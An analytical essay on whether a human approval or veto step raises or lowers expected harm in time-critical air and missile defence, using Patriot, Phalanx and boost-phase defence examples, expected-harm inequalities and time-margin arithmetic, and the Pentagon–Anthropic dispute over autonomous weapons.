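# When a human in the loop raises the risk in time-critical weapons engagements

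## The engagement sequence and where a human can be placed in it

Air and missile defence systems use radars, computers and interceptors to stop aircraft, missiles and drones before they reach their targets. Much of their work consists of time-critical engagements, in which the decision to fire must be made within seconds or minutes or the chance is lost. Automation reached this field early. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider interviewed Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons. Horowitz counted about 40 militaries that have deployed such weapons since the early 1980s. One of his examples is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that an operator can hand over to an algorithm when too many missiles are coming in. Governments and campaigners usually assume that these weapons are safer when a person approves, watches or can stop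 each shot, but others argue that in some engagements the person increases the risk.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued this on a podcast in March 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. He imagined the United States having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which flies at over five times the speed of sound. He said a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes what they're going after", while an automatic counterattack would carry little risk because it would happen in space, against a weapon already heading for the defender. He was talking about Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence programme that is to put weapons in orbit.

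The full conversation, All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), explains that the 90 seconds run until the missile separates and throws out decoys, after which the defender no longer knows which object carries the warhead. The machine's processing and the interceptor's flight use some of that time, and only the remainder, the time margin, is left for the human. Michael also said on the podcast that the Pentagon would not consider a system ready to launch if it posed real risk to civilians, so his claim is narrower than the headline version.

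He told the story to explain a quarrel with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted to keep its model Claude out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In the same report, Anthropic responded by pointing to an earlier statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. It did not argue about the missile. It said it wanted the restriction on weapons because today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Michael said the company had offered him an exception for the hypersonic case, and that he turned it down because he could not foresee every use the military might find over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his version. Still, the two sides may not have disagreed about the 90 seconds,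 because Michael was talking about the limits of the operator and Anthropic about the limits of the machine, and both can affect the same weapon.

### One engagement, step by step

One example is a Patriot battery, a US Army surface-to-air missile unit, guarding an airfield. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the decision cycle that its crew and computer go through. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and other Army air defence systems.

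Before anything appears on the radar, commanders set what the battery may fire at, where and when, and which mode it will run in. These rules are prior authorisation. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, by the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2022), gives a naval example. The Aegis system can track and engage more than 100 targets at once, and the commander of a ship equipped with it chooses a set of "doctrines" in advance, with more automation against one expected threat and less against another.

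Then the radar detects an object. The computer links successive radar returns into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and heading. A person can do little at this stage except monitor. An alert operator might notice that a track jumps about in a way no aircraft could.

Two further steps, classification and identification, are easy to confuse. Classifying the object means deciding whether it is an aircraft, a ballistic missile, a cruise missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the battery's own radar. Identifying it means deciding whose it is. The system can send an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that a friendly or civil aircraft answers with a code. In Hawley's cycle, this is also where humans apply outside information and context, such as a flight schedule or word that a friendly patrol is returning. A crew can get one step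 right and the other wrong, for example by correctly classifying a track as an aircraft but failing to recognize it as friendly.

Next, a person or a machine has to decide whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow a shot. A person can approve or veto the engagement at this step, but that person may not be in the battery. Army Patriot units operate under Air Force control, and when Hawley wrote, the Air Force kept the authority over every Patriot shot. A headquarters may see more of the sky than one battery does, but the battery has to send a request and wait for a reply, and Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this.

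If the answer is yes, the system assigns a launcher and an interceptor to the target. A commander may also influence this assignment, for instance by holding some interceptors back for a second wave. After launch, the only option left to Patriot's operators is to abort the missile in flight.

A single weapon can combine several of these. Davidovic finds three in CODE, a US programme for groups of drones supervised by one person. The operator draws a box on the map for the drones to search, confirms the target they propose, and accepts the plan of attack. The phrase "a human in the loop" applies equally to all three, though the first happens long before any target is in sight and the last just before the weapon fires.

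The sequence can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful engagement is a shot at something the defender should have left alone, such as an airliner. It is called fratricide when the victim belongs to the defender's own or allied forces. A missed engagement is a failure to stop a real attack because the defender fired too late or not at all. Arguments about human control often consider only one of these errors. On the podcast, Michael remarked that mistakes by an automatic anti-drone laser would be tolerable because the laser would just miss the drone. But the laser could also hit a friendly helicopter, and a miss is not harmless if the drone is heading for the base full of sleeping soldiers that he used as his example.

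### In, on and out of the loop

In what Hawley calls in-the-loop control, humans keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. In on-the-loop control, which he also calls supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches an automatic system and intervenes when needed. When the human is out of the loop, the system runs without guidance and nobody can intervene. Hawley uses the word "autonomy" only for this last case.

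Official usage divides the categories differently. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and the US military classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the first version of the US directive, from 2012, which defined a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it could select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". That wording covers a weapon that fires by itself but that an operator can still stop, which Hawley would call only "near-autonomous". *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) uses a sense closer to Hawley's, meaning weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely". These differences lend some support to Horowitz's complaint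 to Schneider that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" refers to.

A more useful question is what the weapon does when the person does nothing. At an approval step it holds its fire, and at a veto step it fires. Patriot's crew can select either arrangement with a switch. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it.

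| Where the person is | If the person does nothing | Error that inaction invites |
|---|---|---|
| Approval step (Patriot, semi-automatic) | The system holds fire | Missed engagement |
| Veto step (Patriot, automatic) | The system fires | Wrongful engagement |
| Authority at a distant headquarters | The system holds fire until word arrives | Missed engagement |
| Prior authorisation only | The system fires at whatever fits the rules | Either, depending on how well the rules fit the situation |

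Switching modes changes the effect of hesitation, even though the crew, radar and console stay the same. If an operator is distracted, unsure or still reading the screen when time runs out, the weapon holds fire in the mode that requires approval and fires in the mode that requires a veto to stop it. A crew that hesitates equally often in both modes will therefore err by failing to fire at real threats in the first and by firing at the wrong targets in the second.

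The veto is also weaker than it sounds. Operators can stop a shot, but Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-none, with few points at which they can influence the engagement logic while it runs.

Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Once Safeguard was authorized to begin, its computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to meet the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded and ambiguous air, where classification and identification errors are much more likely. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle" there, meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it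 in the 1991 Gulf War because engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly. In 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American.

Hawley, who is no enthusiast for automation, agrees with Michael about the edge of space, and for much the same reason. He would agree much less readily about the laser over the base, which has to work in the same low, busy airspace as Patriot. Even in space there is some risk, because a rocket launched from Chinese territory may be carrying a satellite, and shooting it down would be a wrongful engagement with very serious consequences. When Michael refers to "something that's trying to get you," he assumes the system has already classified and identified the object correctly.

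Where the person sits often depends on orders rather than engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in the field. Future systems may let users adjust this in battle. Defense Daily reports that the head of Golden Dome wants its users to be able to choose any degree of automation "from none to fully automated".

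### The claim and the presumption it opposes

The claim is that in some time-critical engagements, requiring a person to act at a particular point raises the total expected harm from wrongful and missed engagements, compared with the same system without that requirement or with the person's judgement placed elsewhere. The person might take too long, misread the display, give an order that conflicts with what the machine is doing, or approve without checking. A commander who sets good rules an hour beforehand is also exercising human judgement, and someone who accepts the claim in full may want more of that and less last-second approval.

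The claim is true if the human step does harm in some engagements, whether few or many, so it also implies nothing about the average case. Michael's scenario may be one of them, but he offered it as a hypothetical and gave no figures for how often an operator or an algorithm would get it wrong.

Davidovic gave the more careful version four years earlier. She wrote that a system with a human in the loop will sometimes work less well than the same system without one, and that whether this is true of a given system is an empirical question. She suggests that likely cases include ship self-defence at superhuman speed and large drone groups, in which hundreds of aircraft share data and change their behaviour faster than an operator can follow. She presents no measurements for either, so her essay does not settle the question. Her argument can also support human control, since she says that if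 a system is safer with a person confirming each target, then obviously a person should do so.

Many supporters of human control have reasons other than safety. They think that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, and that somebody must be answerable when a strike goes wrong. Davidovic doubts that choosing one target differs morally from defining a class of targets on equally good information. But one can reject that view and still accept the claim about harm, which concerns only what happens when the weapon fires or fails to fire.

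The claim contradicts a presumption that the person is the fail-safe who catches the machine's errors. Amodei relies on this presumption when he writes that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to show the "critical judgment" of trained troops. The Department of Defense asks for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase broad enough to cover every row of the table above. A bill that a US Senate panel approved in 2026 is more specific. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would require supervision by human operators, a means to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control.

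In the 1980s, Congress applied the presumption to a case much like Michael's scenario. Hawley quotes a statute that barred federal agencies from developing command systems able to open fire on ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". During those phases, the rocket climbs under power and then releases its warheads and decoys, which is roughly the part of the flight covered by Michael's 90 seconds. The law required human approval within that period, possibly from a distant authority.

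*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revised Pentagon targeting doctrine under which systems in which a human initiates actions are expected to give way to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used here, that could turn approval steps into veto steps, but a Pentagon official told Bloomberg in reply that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

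The best argument for the presumption comes from Hawley's own account of brittleness. Algorithms work in black and white, he writes, and the grey cases are left to the human operators, "if they have the time and expertise". A presumption is a rule for what to do when better evidence is missing, so a few cases in which the human step did harm would not overturn it. They would show that it should apply only when the operators have the time and expertise Hawley describes. It is doubtful that Michael's 90 seconds give them enough time.

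## When a human step lowers expected harm and when it raises it

Whether a person should have to approve a shot depends on how often the computer is wrong, how often the operator would notice, and how much harm the delay causes. One inequality combines these factors. Suppose a defence system's computer has labelled a batch of tracks hostile. The system would fire at all of them on its own, but an approval step limits it to the tracks a person approves and delays those shots.

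| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of the flagged tracks that are truly hostile | varies |
| F | Harm of a wrongful engagement | 100 |
| M | Harm of an attack that gets through | 100 |
| k₀ | Chance of interception without the human delay | 0.9 |
| k₁ | Chance of interception with the human delay | 0.7 |
| h | Share of real threats the person approves | 0.95 |
| f | Share of false ones the person approves | 0.5 |

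The values on the right are invented, and they serve only to show how the arithmetic works.

### The inequality

Without a human step, the expected harm per flagged track is

(1 − p)F + p(1 − k₀)M

The first term covers the false tracks. The system shoots at all of them, and F is the average harm per shot, counting both hits and misses. The second term covers the real threats that the interceptor fails to stop.

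With an approval step, the system shoots at only a share f of the false tracks. It stops a real threat only if the person approves the shot and the delayed interceptor then hits, which has probability hk₁. The expected harm becomes

(1 − p)fF + p(1 − hk₁)M

Subtract this from the first expression, and the approval step turns out to lower expected harm only if

(1 − p)(1 − f)F > p(k₀ − hk₁)M

The left side is the harm from wrongful engagements that the person prevents. The right side is the harm from extra attacks that get through because the person took time or refused a shot at a real threat.

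With the invented numbers, the left side is 50(1 − p) and the right side is 23.5p. The two are equal at p = 50/73.5, so the step helps only when p is below about 68%. If the person approves 90% of the false tracks instead of half, the left side shrinks to 10(1 − p) and the limit falls to about 30%. An operator who approves everything prevents no wrongful engagements, but the delay still causes missed interceptions, so the step raises expected harm whenever any of the threats are real.

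Most of the lost interception in this example comes from delay, which accounts for 0.2 of the 0.235 gap k₀ − hk₁. The other 0.035 comes from real threats that the person refuses to engage. An operator who never refused a real threat would raise the limit only from 68% to 71%, whereas removing the delay would raise it to about 92%. If the target is still out of range, the system has to wait anyway, so a person who decides in the meantime adds no delay.

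The ratio of F to M matters as much as accuracy. The limit drops from 68% to about 18% if an attack that gets through does ten times the harm of a wrongful engagement, and rises to about 96% if the wrongful engagement is ten times worse. Two people who agree on every error rate could therefore still disagree about the approval step, because one is worried about shooting down an airliner and the other about letting a warhead through.

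### Crowded skies and missile barrages

In another example with invented numbers, a radar tracks 100,000 civil and friendly flights in a peacetime year. Its computer mislabels one flight in 10,000 as hostile, producing ten false alarms. If one real attack comes that year and the computer flags it, p is one in eleven, or about 9%. Even an operator who approved nine out of ten false tracks would then lower expected harm, and F is also higher if the false track is an airliner full of passengers.

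Now suppose that 100 missiles arrive together while ten friendly aircraft are in the air, and in the confusion the computer mislabels two of the aircraft. The error rate is far worse than in peacetime, yet p is 98%. With the original numbers, the approval step now causes about 23 times as much harm as it prevents. The real ratio would probably be worse, because tracks queue up for the operator's attention, which lowers k₁ and leaves less time to spot the false ones.

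Scharre (2016), of the Center for a New American Security, accepts this point in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, although he wrote the report largely to defend the human's place in the loop. He writes that in chess, teams of a human and a computer could beat computers playing alone, but when there were only 30 to 60 seconds to move, the human added nothing and might introduce errors. He likens this to defence against a saturation attack, in which more threats arrive at once than the defender can handle one by one.

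Real values of p are hard to find. Scharre reports that Patriot made 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war and that two of them, or 18%, killed friendly aircrew. The inequality requires p to be measured across all the tracks that the computer flagged, including any that crews rejected. Those 11 engagements are only the shots that Patriot units took, some of them after a crew had approved, so the other 82% can't be treated as p and compared with the 68% limit. The sample is also very small.

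The same war shows why a single p for a weapon would mislead anyway. According to a Defense Science Board task force that Scharre quotes, 60 Patriot batteries operated while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. A battery had many friendly aircraft overhead for most of the campaign and might face ballistic missiles for a few minutes, so a standing order for the whole campaign has to suit both situations.

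### When approval becomes a veto

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised a ten-level scale of automation on which approval and veto are neighbours, at levels 5 and 6. For a weapon that fires as soon as it is ready unless someone has already stopped it, the human delay disappears, and k₀ replaces k₁:

(1 − p)(1 − f)F > pk₀(1 − h)M

Here h and f are the shares of real and false tracks that the person lets through. Both are likely to rise from their earlier values, because hesitation now lets a shot go ahead. If they stayed the same, the limit would rise to 92%, which would make the veto look much better than approval. Designers could try to prevent the increase in h and f by making the weapon pause for objections, but that would bring back the delay.

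Suppose a person with a veto lets the system engage 98% of real threats and 90% of false ones. The expected harm per 100 flagged tracks is then as follows.

| Truly hostile (p) | No human step | Veto step | Approval step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,100 | 8,218 | 4,835 |
| 50% | 5,500 | 5,090 | 4,175 |
| 70% | 3,700 | 3,526 | 3,845 |
| 90% | 1,900 | 1,962 | 3,515 |

Expected harm is lowest with human approval when p is below about 65%, with a human veto when p is between about 65% and 85%, and with no human at this step when p is higher. The veto never changes expected harm much in either direction, because the person holding it stops only one false track in ten.

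Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, write that a Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode to engage a ballistic missile hands control to the computer. They credit automatic mode with stopping missiles in both Gulf wars, but say this came with an unacceptable number of fratricides. By Scharre's account, however, the crew that shot down the British aircraft in 2003 was working in semi-automatic mode and approved the shot, so the lack of human approval does not explain all of the fratricides.

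The choice between the two can also depend on what the designer wants to minimise. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reports a computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant, run with operators and automation of varying reliability. His team compared approval, veto, and a mode in which the computer acts and then informs the operator. Veto gave the shortest expected time to finish the procedure, while acting first and then informing the operator gave the lowest mental workload. Both matter to a weapon crew, since an overloaded operator will judge the next track worse.

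### Earlier calculations of who should decide

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion for deciding whether a human or a machine should detect failures in a system. A designer needs the probabilities that each will miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, the prior probability of a failure, and the benefits of right decisions and the harms of wrong ones. The designer then calculates the expected value of using each and picks the higher. Designers can also use the method to compare modes of automation.

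The weapons inequality has the same ingredients, but it places the person after the machine, whereas Sheridan and Parasuraman ask which of the two should do the job. This changes which human error rates matter. If an operator working alone can tell airliners from attackers 95% of the time, we can't estimate f from that figure, because f covers only airliners that the computer has already mistaken for attackers, and the operator knows what the computer concluded. Time also needs separate treatment, because Sheridan and Parasuraman don't list it among their inputs, so a correct decision that comes too late would have to be counted as a miss.

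Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, centred his analysis on time. He considered an airliner accelerating for take-off when an alert indicates that an engine has failed. Below a speed called V1, the pilot should abort the take-off. From V1 onwards, the pilot should continue, climb away and return for an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop and, if so, start braking. Inagaki notes that there are reports every year of aircraft overrunning the runway after pilots aborted when they should have continued.

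Inagaki's model assumes that the sensor can give a false alert, that the pilot may hesitate or misread the situation, and that the loss from a wrong or late decision varies with the circumstances. A burst tyre or a bird strike, for example, can feel much like a failed engine. Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert with the pilot in charge and with the computer in charge. He found that the pilot should decide well below V1, and that the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation. He concluded that designers should neither automate the decision fully nor always leave it to the pilot.

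The pilot's skill and the sensor are the same at both speeds, but the time left has changed. In the weapons inequality, that change would appear as a lower k₁. An approval step may therefore be justified when a target is first seen at long range, but not for the same target a minute later. The analogy is limited because a pilot faces no enemy trying to fool the sensor, and the computer on the runway only has to choose between stopping and going.

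In experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, a better display did not make the handover unnecessary, because decisions were more accurate when authority shifted between pilot and computer than when only the display was improved. The improved display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". Inagaki had proposed this change because "Engine failure" calls for opposite actions before and after V1, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure.

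Patriot's crew makes the shift by hand, which takes attention when they have little to spare. The laboratory studies that Inagaki reviews have mixed results on whether this works. In one, people managed their tasks more efficiently when they chose when to call on the automation. In another, the computer's timing was better when the workload could jump without warning. In a third, tired people were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. The conditions in the last two studies resemble a missile attack at the end of a long watch. One existing alternative is a ground-collision system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. But Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) caution in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* that people may not accept automation that takes over decisions in this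 way.

### What the calculation leaves out

The inequality covers only tracks that the computer has flagged. Approval and veto can only prevent shots that the computer proposes, so if it mistakes an incoming missile for a friendly aircraft, or never detects it, the operator has nothing to approve or veto. An operator who searches the radar picture independently and can order an engagement might catch some of those missiles, but the inequality doesn't include that benefit.

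The value of p can also change once the designer knows that a person will check. *Systems with Human Monitors* models an automatic alarm and the person who checks it as a single detector with two parts, each receiving noisy and partly overlapping information. Designers usually set the alarm to the threshold that works best for the alarm alone, but in the paper's analysis this is not the best threshold for the pair. With an approval step in place, a designer might let the computer flag more doubtful tracks and rely on the operator to reject the bad ones. Fewer real attacks would then go unflagged, but p would fall, and the comparison with an unattended machine would have to be redone with that machine at its own best setting.

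The overlap between the person's information and the computer's also affects f. A person who sees only the radar data that misled the computer will tend to approve its mistakes, while someone who also has the flight schedule or a report from another radar has a better chance of stopping them.

Escalation is harder to fit into the formula, because F is the same for every wrongful engagement, whereas a shot at the wrong aircraft during a crisis might start a war. Scharre's example is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre adds that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack.

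Petrov's case is a strong argument for human judgement in decisions about nuclear retaliation, but a weaker one for an approval step in missile defence. A mistaken counterattack would have been as harmful as any mistake could be. It also would not have stopped the five reported missiles, so the Soviet side lost no chance to intercept them by waiting, though it might have lost the chance to launch its own missiles before they were hit. In air defence, a mistaken shot usually does less harm, and waiting is usually more dangerous because the crew can lose its chance to intercept.

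The formula also counts only outcomes, so it leaves out objections based on dignity or accountability. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) calls for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, in a debate about whether such weapons would be legal and desirable as well as safe. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, instead recommended that diplomats in the United Nations weapons talks focus less on human control as such and more on preventing inadvertent engagements, by whatever process. Using an expected-harm calculation means adopting CNA's emphasis on outcomes.

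### One software fault in many weapons

The inequality treats each track as a separate event, but Scharre's main argument for a human step is that machine errors are not independent. He leaves law and morality aside and assumes that the weapon works properly under most conditions. He worries about how much harm a failing weapon can do before somebody corrects it, which he calls its damage potential. This depends on the weapon's payload, rate of fire and range, and on how long the correction takes.

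He compares several weapons that could use the same sensor to find enemy radars, and supposes that the sensor has a fault that makes it mistake friendly or civilian objects for targets. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar the operator has chosen, and if one goes astray, the operator can stop firing them. Harpy, a loitering weapon, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across a wrong target, but it can destroy only one. A hypothetical drone that carried several missiles and needed no human approval to fire could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If a person had to approve each shot, the damage the drone could do would be about as limited as HARM's.

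Scharre then considers a fleet of identical weapons. They run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them, and an enemy who hacks one may be able to hack the rest. People make mistakes too, but he thinks it "extremely unlikely" that thousands of people across a battlefield would make precisely the same mistake in precisely the same way. An autonomous weapon might therefore fail less often than one under human control and still be more dangerous, because a whole fleet could attack friendly forces at once.

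Scharre does not think that testing can remove this risk. He cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that in complex systems where one failure quickly sets off another, rare accidents become inevitable with enough use. In Scharre's hypothetical example, a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide could destroy hundreds of friendly aircraft over the millions of encounters possible in a campaign like Iraq, even though those odds would sound safe to policymakers.

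Scharre compares a person in the loop to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, which halts trading when prices fall too fast. He argues that requiring human approval for each shot keeps one failure from turning into many. He admits that people were in the loop when Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but they also regained control and halted the system before it could shoot down more. He thinks that if nobody had been able to halt it, the misidentification that brought down the British aircraft could well have happened again. The day after that shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it.

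Shared software does not by itself change the expected number of wrongful shots. If 100 batteries each have a 1% chance of one wrongful shot and their faults are independent, the expected number is one. If they all share a single fault that has a 1% chance of appearing, then usually nothing happens and occasionally all 100 fire, but the expected number is still one. Shared software raises the expected harm if losing 100 aircraft in an hour is more than 100 times as bad as losing one, which seems likely in a war, or if people would have stopped the batteries after the first few losses. Scharre's argument needs at least one of these conditions, and he gives reasons to believe both.

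Scharre's claim about human variety is less secure, because crews go through the same training and look at the same displays. He quotes an Army investigation that criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". If every crew accepts whatever the computer recommends, their approval won't stop a software fault from causing the same error across many systems, at least until news of the first loss spreads. Human approval protects against such faults when the people giving it have other information or have learned to doubt the machine.

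The circuit breaker also does not require a person to approve every shot. According to Scharre, the damage in 2003 was limited because people could see that something had gone wrong and stop the system. A veto step allows that too, provided the weapon fires slowly enough for someone to notice the first mistake before the last interceptor is fired. Scharre accepts automatic modes against saturation attacks for this reason, and he points out that today's versions defend occupied ships, bases and vehicles, where people can physically disable the weapon if the software stops responding to their commands.

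## The cost of delay

If a person takes ten seconds to approve a shot, the delay does no harm when the defender has a minute to spare, but it may lose the ship when the defender has only five seconds. The earlier example used invented figures, in which delay cut the chance of interception from 0.9 to 0.7. The real loss depends on the time margin, which follows from a few properties of the radar, the threat and the interceptor.

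### The time margin

time margin = (D − m)/v − m/u − s

Here D is the range at which the radar detects the threat, m is the shortest range at which an interception still protects the defender, v is the speed of the threat, u is the speed of the interceptor, and s is the time the computer needs to form a track and work out a shot. The first term is the time the threat takes to fly from D to m. The interceptor has to reach m at the same moment as the threat, so the formula subtracts the interceptor's flight time as well as s.

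Suppose a ship's radar detects a sea-skimming missile 25 km away, flying 3 m above the waves. That is about as far as a radar 20 m above the water can see such a missile, because of the curve of the Earth. Let the minimum range be 2 km, the interceptor's speed 800 m/s and the processing time 8 seconds. If the missile flies at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the margin is 76.7 − 2.5 − 8, or about 66 seconds. At 900 m/s, it is 25.6 − 2.5 − 8, or about 15 seconds.

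The margin shrinks by a larger factor than the speed grows, because processing and flight still take 10.5 seconds. A faster interceptor would barely help, since its flight to the 2 km limit takes only 2.5 seconds. Raising the radar from 20 to 40 m would extend the horizon by nearly 8 km, adding about 25 seconds against the slower missile and 8 against the faster one. A designer who wants to keep a person in the decision should probably consider the sensors first.

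An operator can also decide within the margin and still lose the chance of a second shot. Defenders prefer to fire, see whether the interceptor hit, and fire again if it missed. Suppose that seeing a miss and launching again takes 3 seconds. For the second interceptor to meet the missile by the 2 km limit, the first has to meet the slower missile at about 3.7 km and the faster one at about 7 km. To keep both shots, the operator must decide within 59 seconds against the slower missile and within about 3 seconds against the faster one. An operator who takes 10 seconds against the faster missile loses the second shot, despite deciding 5 seconds before the margin runs out.

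If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting and the shots are independent, two shots stop 91% of missiles and one stops 70%, which is almost exactly the drop from 0.9 to 0.7 in the earlier example. The second shot adds less protection if both interceptors would miss for the same reason, such as jamming. Delay against the faster missile therefore reduces protection in steps. A delay of up to 3 seconds leaves time for both shots, a delay of 3 to 15 seconds leaves time for only one, and after a longer delay the missile gets through.

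### Several missiles at once

In a saturation attack, the operator must divide the margin among the incoming missiles. An operator who needs 10 seconds for each track can handle six tracks in 66 seconds but only one in 15.

If ten real missiles appear together and each interceptor again has a 70% chance of a hit, an automatic system that can control all ten engagements gets two shots at each missile and lets through 0.9 of them on average. An operator who approves the slower missiles one by one gets two shots at each of the first five, one at the sixth and none at the other four, so about 4.8 get through. Against the faster missiles, the operator gets one shot at one missile, and 9.3 get through. These figures leave out false tracks, which are the reason for having an operator, but the operator would have to prevent a great deal of harm from wrongful engagements to make up for about eight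 extra hits in the faster case.

The time between missiles matters as much as their number. If they arrive more than 10 seconds apart, one operator can keep up with any number of them. More operators also help, provided they don't have to consult each other about who handles which track. A crew could also approve all ten tracks in one decision. That would remove nearly all of the delay, but each track would get only about a second of attention, and the crew could easily miss an airliner among the ten.

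### From tanks to ships

The same arithmetic with round numbers shows how widely the time available varies between weapons that people often discuss together.

| Defence | Illustrative threat | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Active protection on a vehicle | Rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 m at 250 m/s | 0.4 s from firing to impact |
| Close-in ship gun | Missile 1.6 km away at 300 m/s | 5 s to impact |
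| Rocket and mortar defence | Mortar bomb in flight for 30 s, less 5 s for tracking and 5 s for gunfire | 20 s to decide |
| Ship's interceptor missile | Sea-skimmer seen at 25 km, at 900 or 300 m/s | 15 or 66 s to decide |
| Ship's interceptor missile | Propeller drone seen at 25 km, at 50 m/s | About 7½ minutes to decide |

A tank's active protection system shoots down rockets just before they hit the vehicle. Nobody can approve a shot in the four-tenths of a second available, so the crew makes its real decision when it switches the system on, perhaps with its own infantry standing close by. The crew of a ship with a gun such as Phalanx is in nearly the same position. In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away, roughly 5 seconds before it would have hit.

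Most of the threats in the Red Sea were slower. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) write in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that warships there defeated hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors costing a hundred times as much as their targets. A crew facing a drone at 50 m/s has minutes to identify it and perhaps choose a cheaper weapon. The same ship may therefore need a gun that fires automatically in the last mile and a person who approves every shot at 20 km.

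In mortar defence, twenty seconds would be enough for an operator to check whether a friendly helicopter is in the line of fire, but not to phone anyone about it. Gopalaswamy and Dant cite Israel's Home Front Command as a model for fast automation because a radar detection there can trigger a public warning within seconds, without a human, under rules that people wrote and rehearsed beforehand. But a mistaken siren only sends people to a shelter, while a mistaken burst of gunfire can bring down the helicopter. The case for a human check is therefore strong only for the decision to fire, although both decisions are equally urgent.

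### Thirty seconds in orbit

Boost-phase missile defence aims to hit an intercontinental missile while its engines are burning, which lasts three to five minutes. The interceptor may have to cross hundreds of kilometres in that time, so every second spent deciding reduces the distance it can cover.

The American Physical Society, the main professional body for physicists in the United States, has published two studies that estimate the time available to intercept a missile. The more recent, *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), models interceptors in low orbit against two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the faster-burning, solid-fuelled Hwasong-18. It assumes that satellites detect the Hwasong-15 at 45 seconds after launch and that the system can aim an interceptor 20 seconds later. The interceptor must hit the missile by 285 seconds,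 so it has 220 seconds to fly if it is fired at once. For the Hwasong-18, the system can fire at 45 seconds and the interceptor must hit by 165, which leaves 120 seconds.

They then calculated how many interceptors must be in orbit for at least one to be within reach of each missile at any moment, both for a system that fires almost automatically and for one that allows 30 seconds to decide.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors, no decision time | Interceptors, 30 s to decide |
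|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The same half-minute increases the number of interceptors needed by 25% to 40% against the slow-burning Hwasong-15 and by 125% against the fast-burning Hwasong-18. A rough calculation shows why. Each interceptor covers a circle around its position, so the number needed rises with the inverse square of its reach. The modelled interceptor accelerates at about 10 g to 4 km/s, which takes 41 seconds and loses it the equivalent of 20 seconds at full speed. Thirty seconds of deciding cuts the useful flight time from about 200 to 170 seconds for the Hwasong-15 and from 100 to 70 for the Hwasong-18. Squaring those ratios gives increases of about 40% and 100%, close to the study's results. By the same rule, allowing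 a full minute to decide would require about 10,000 interceptors against one Hwasong-18.

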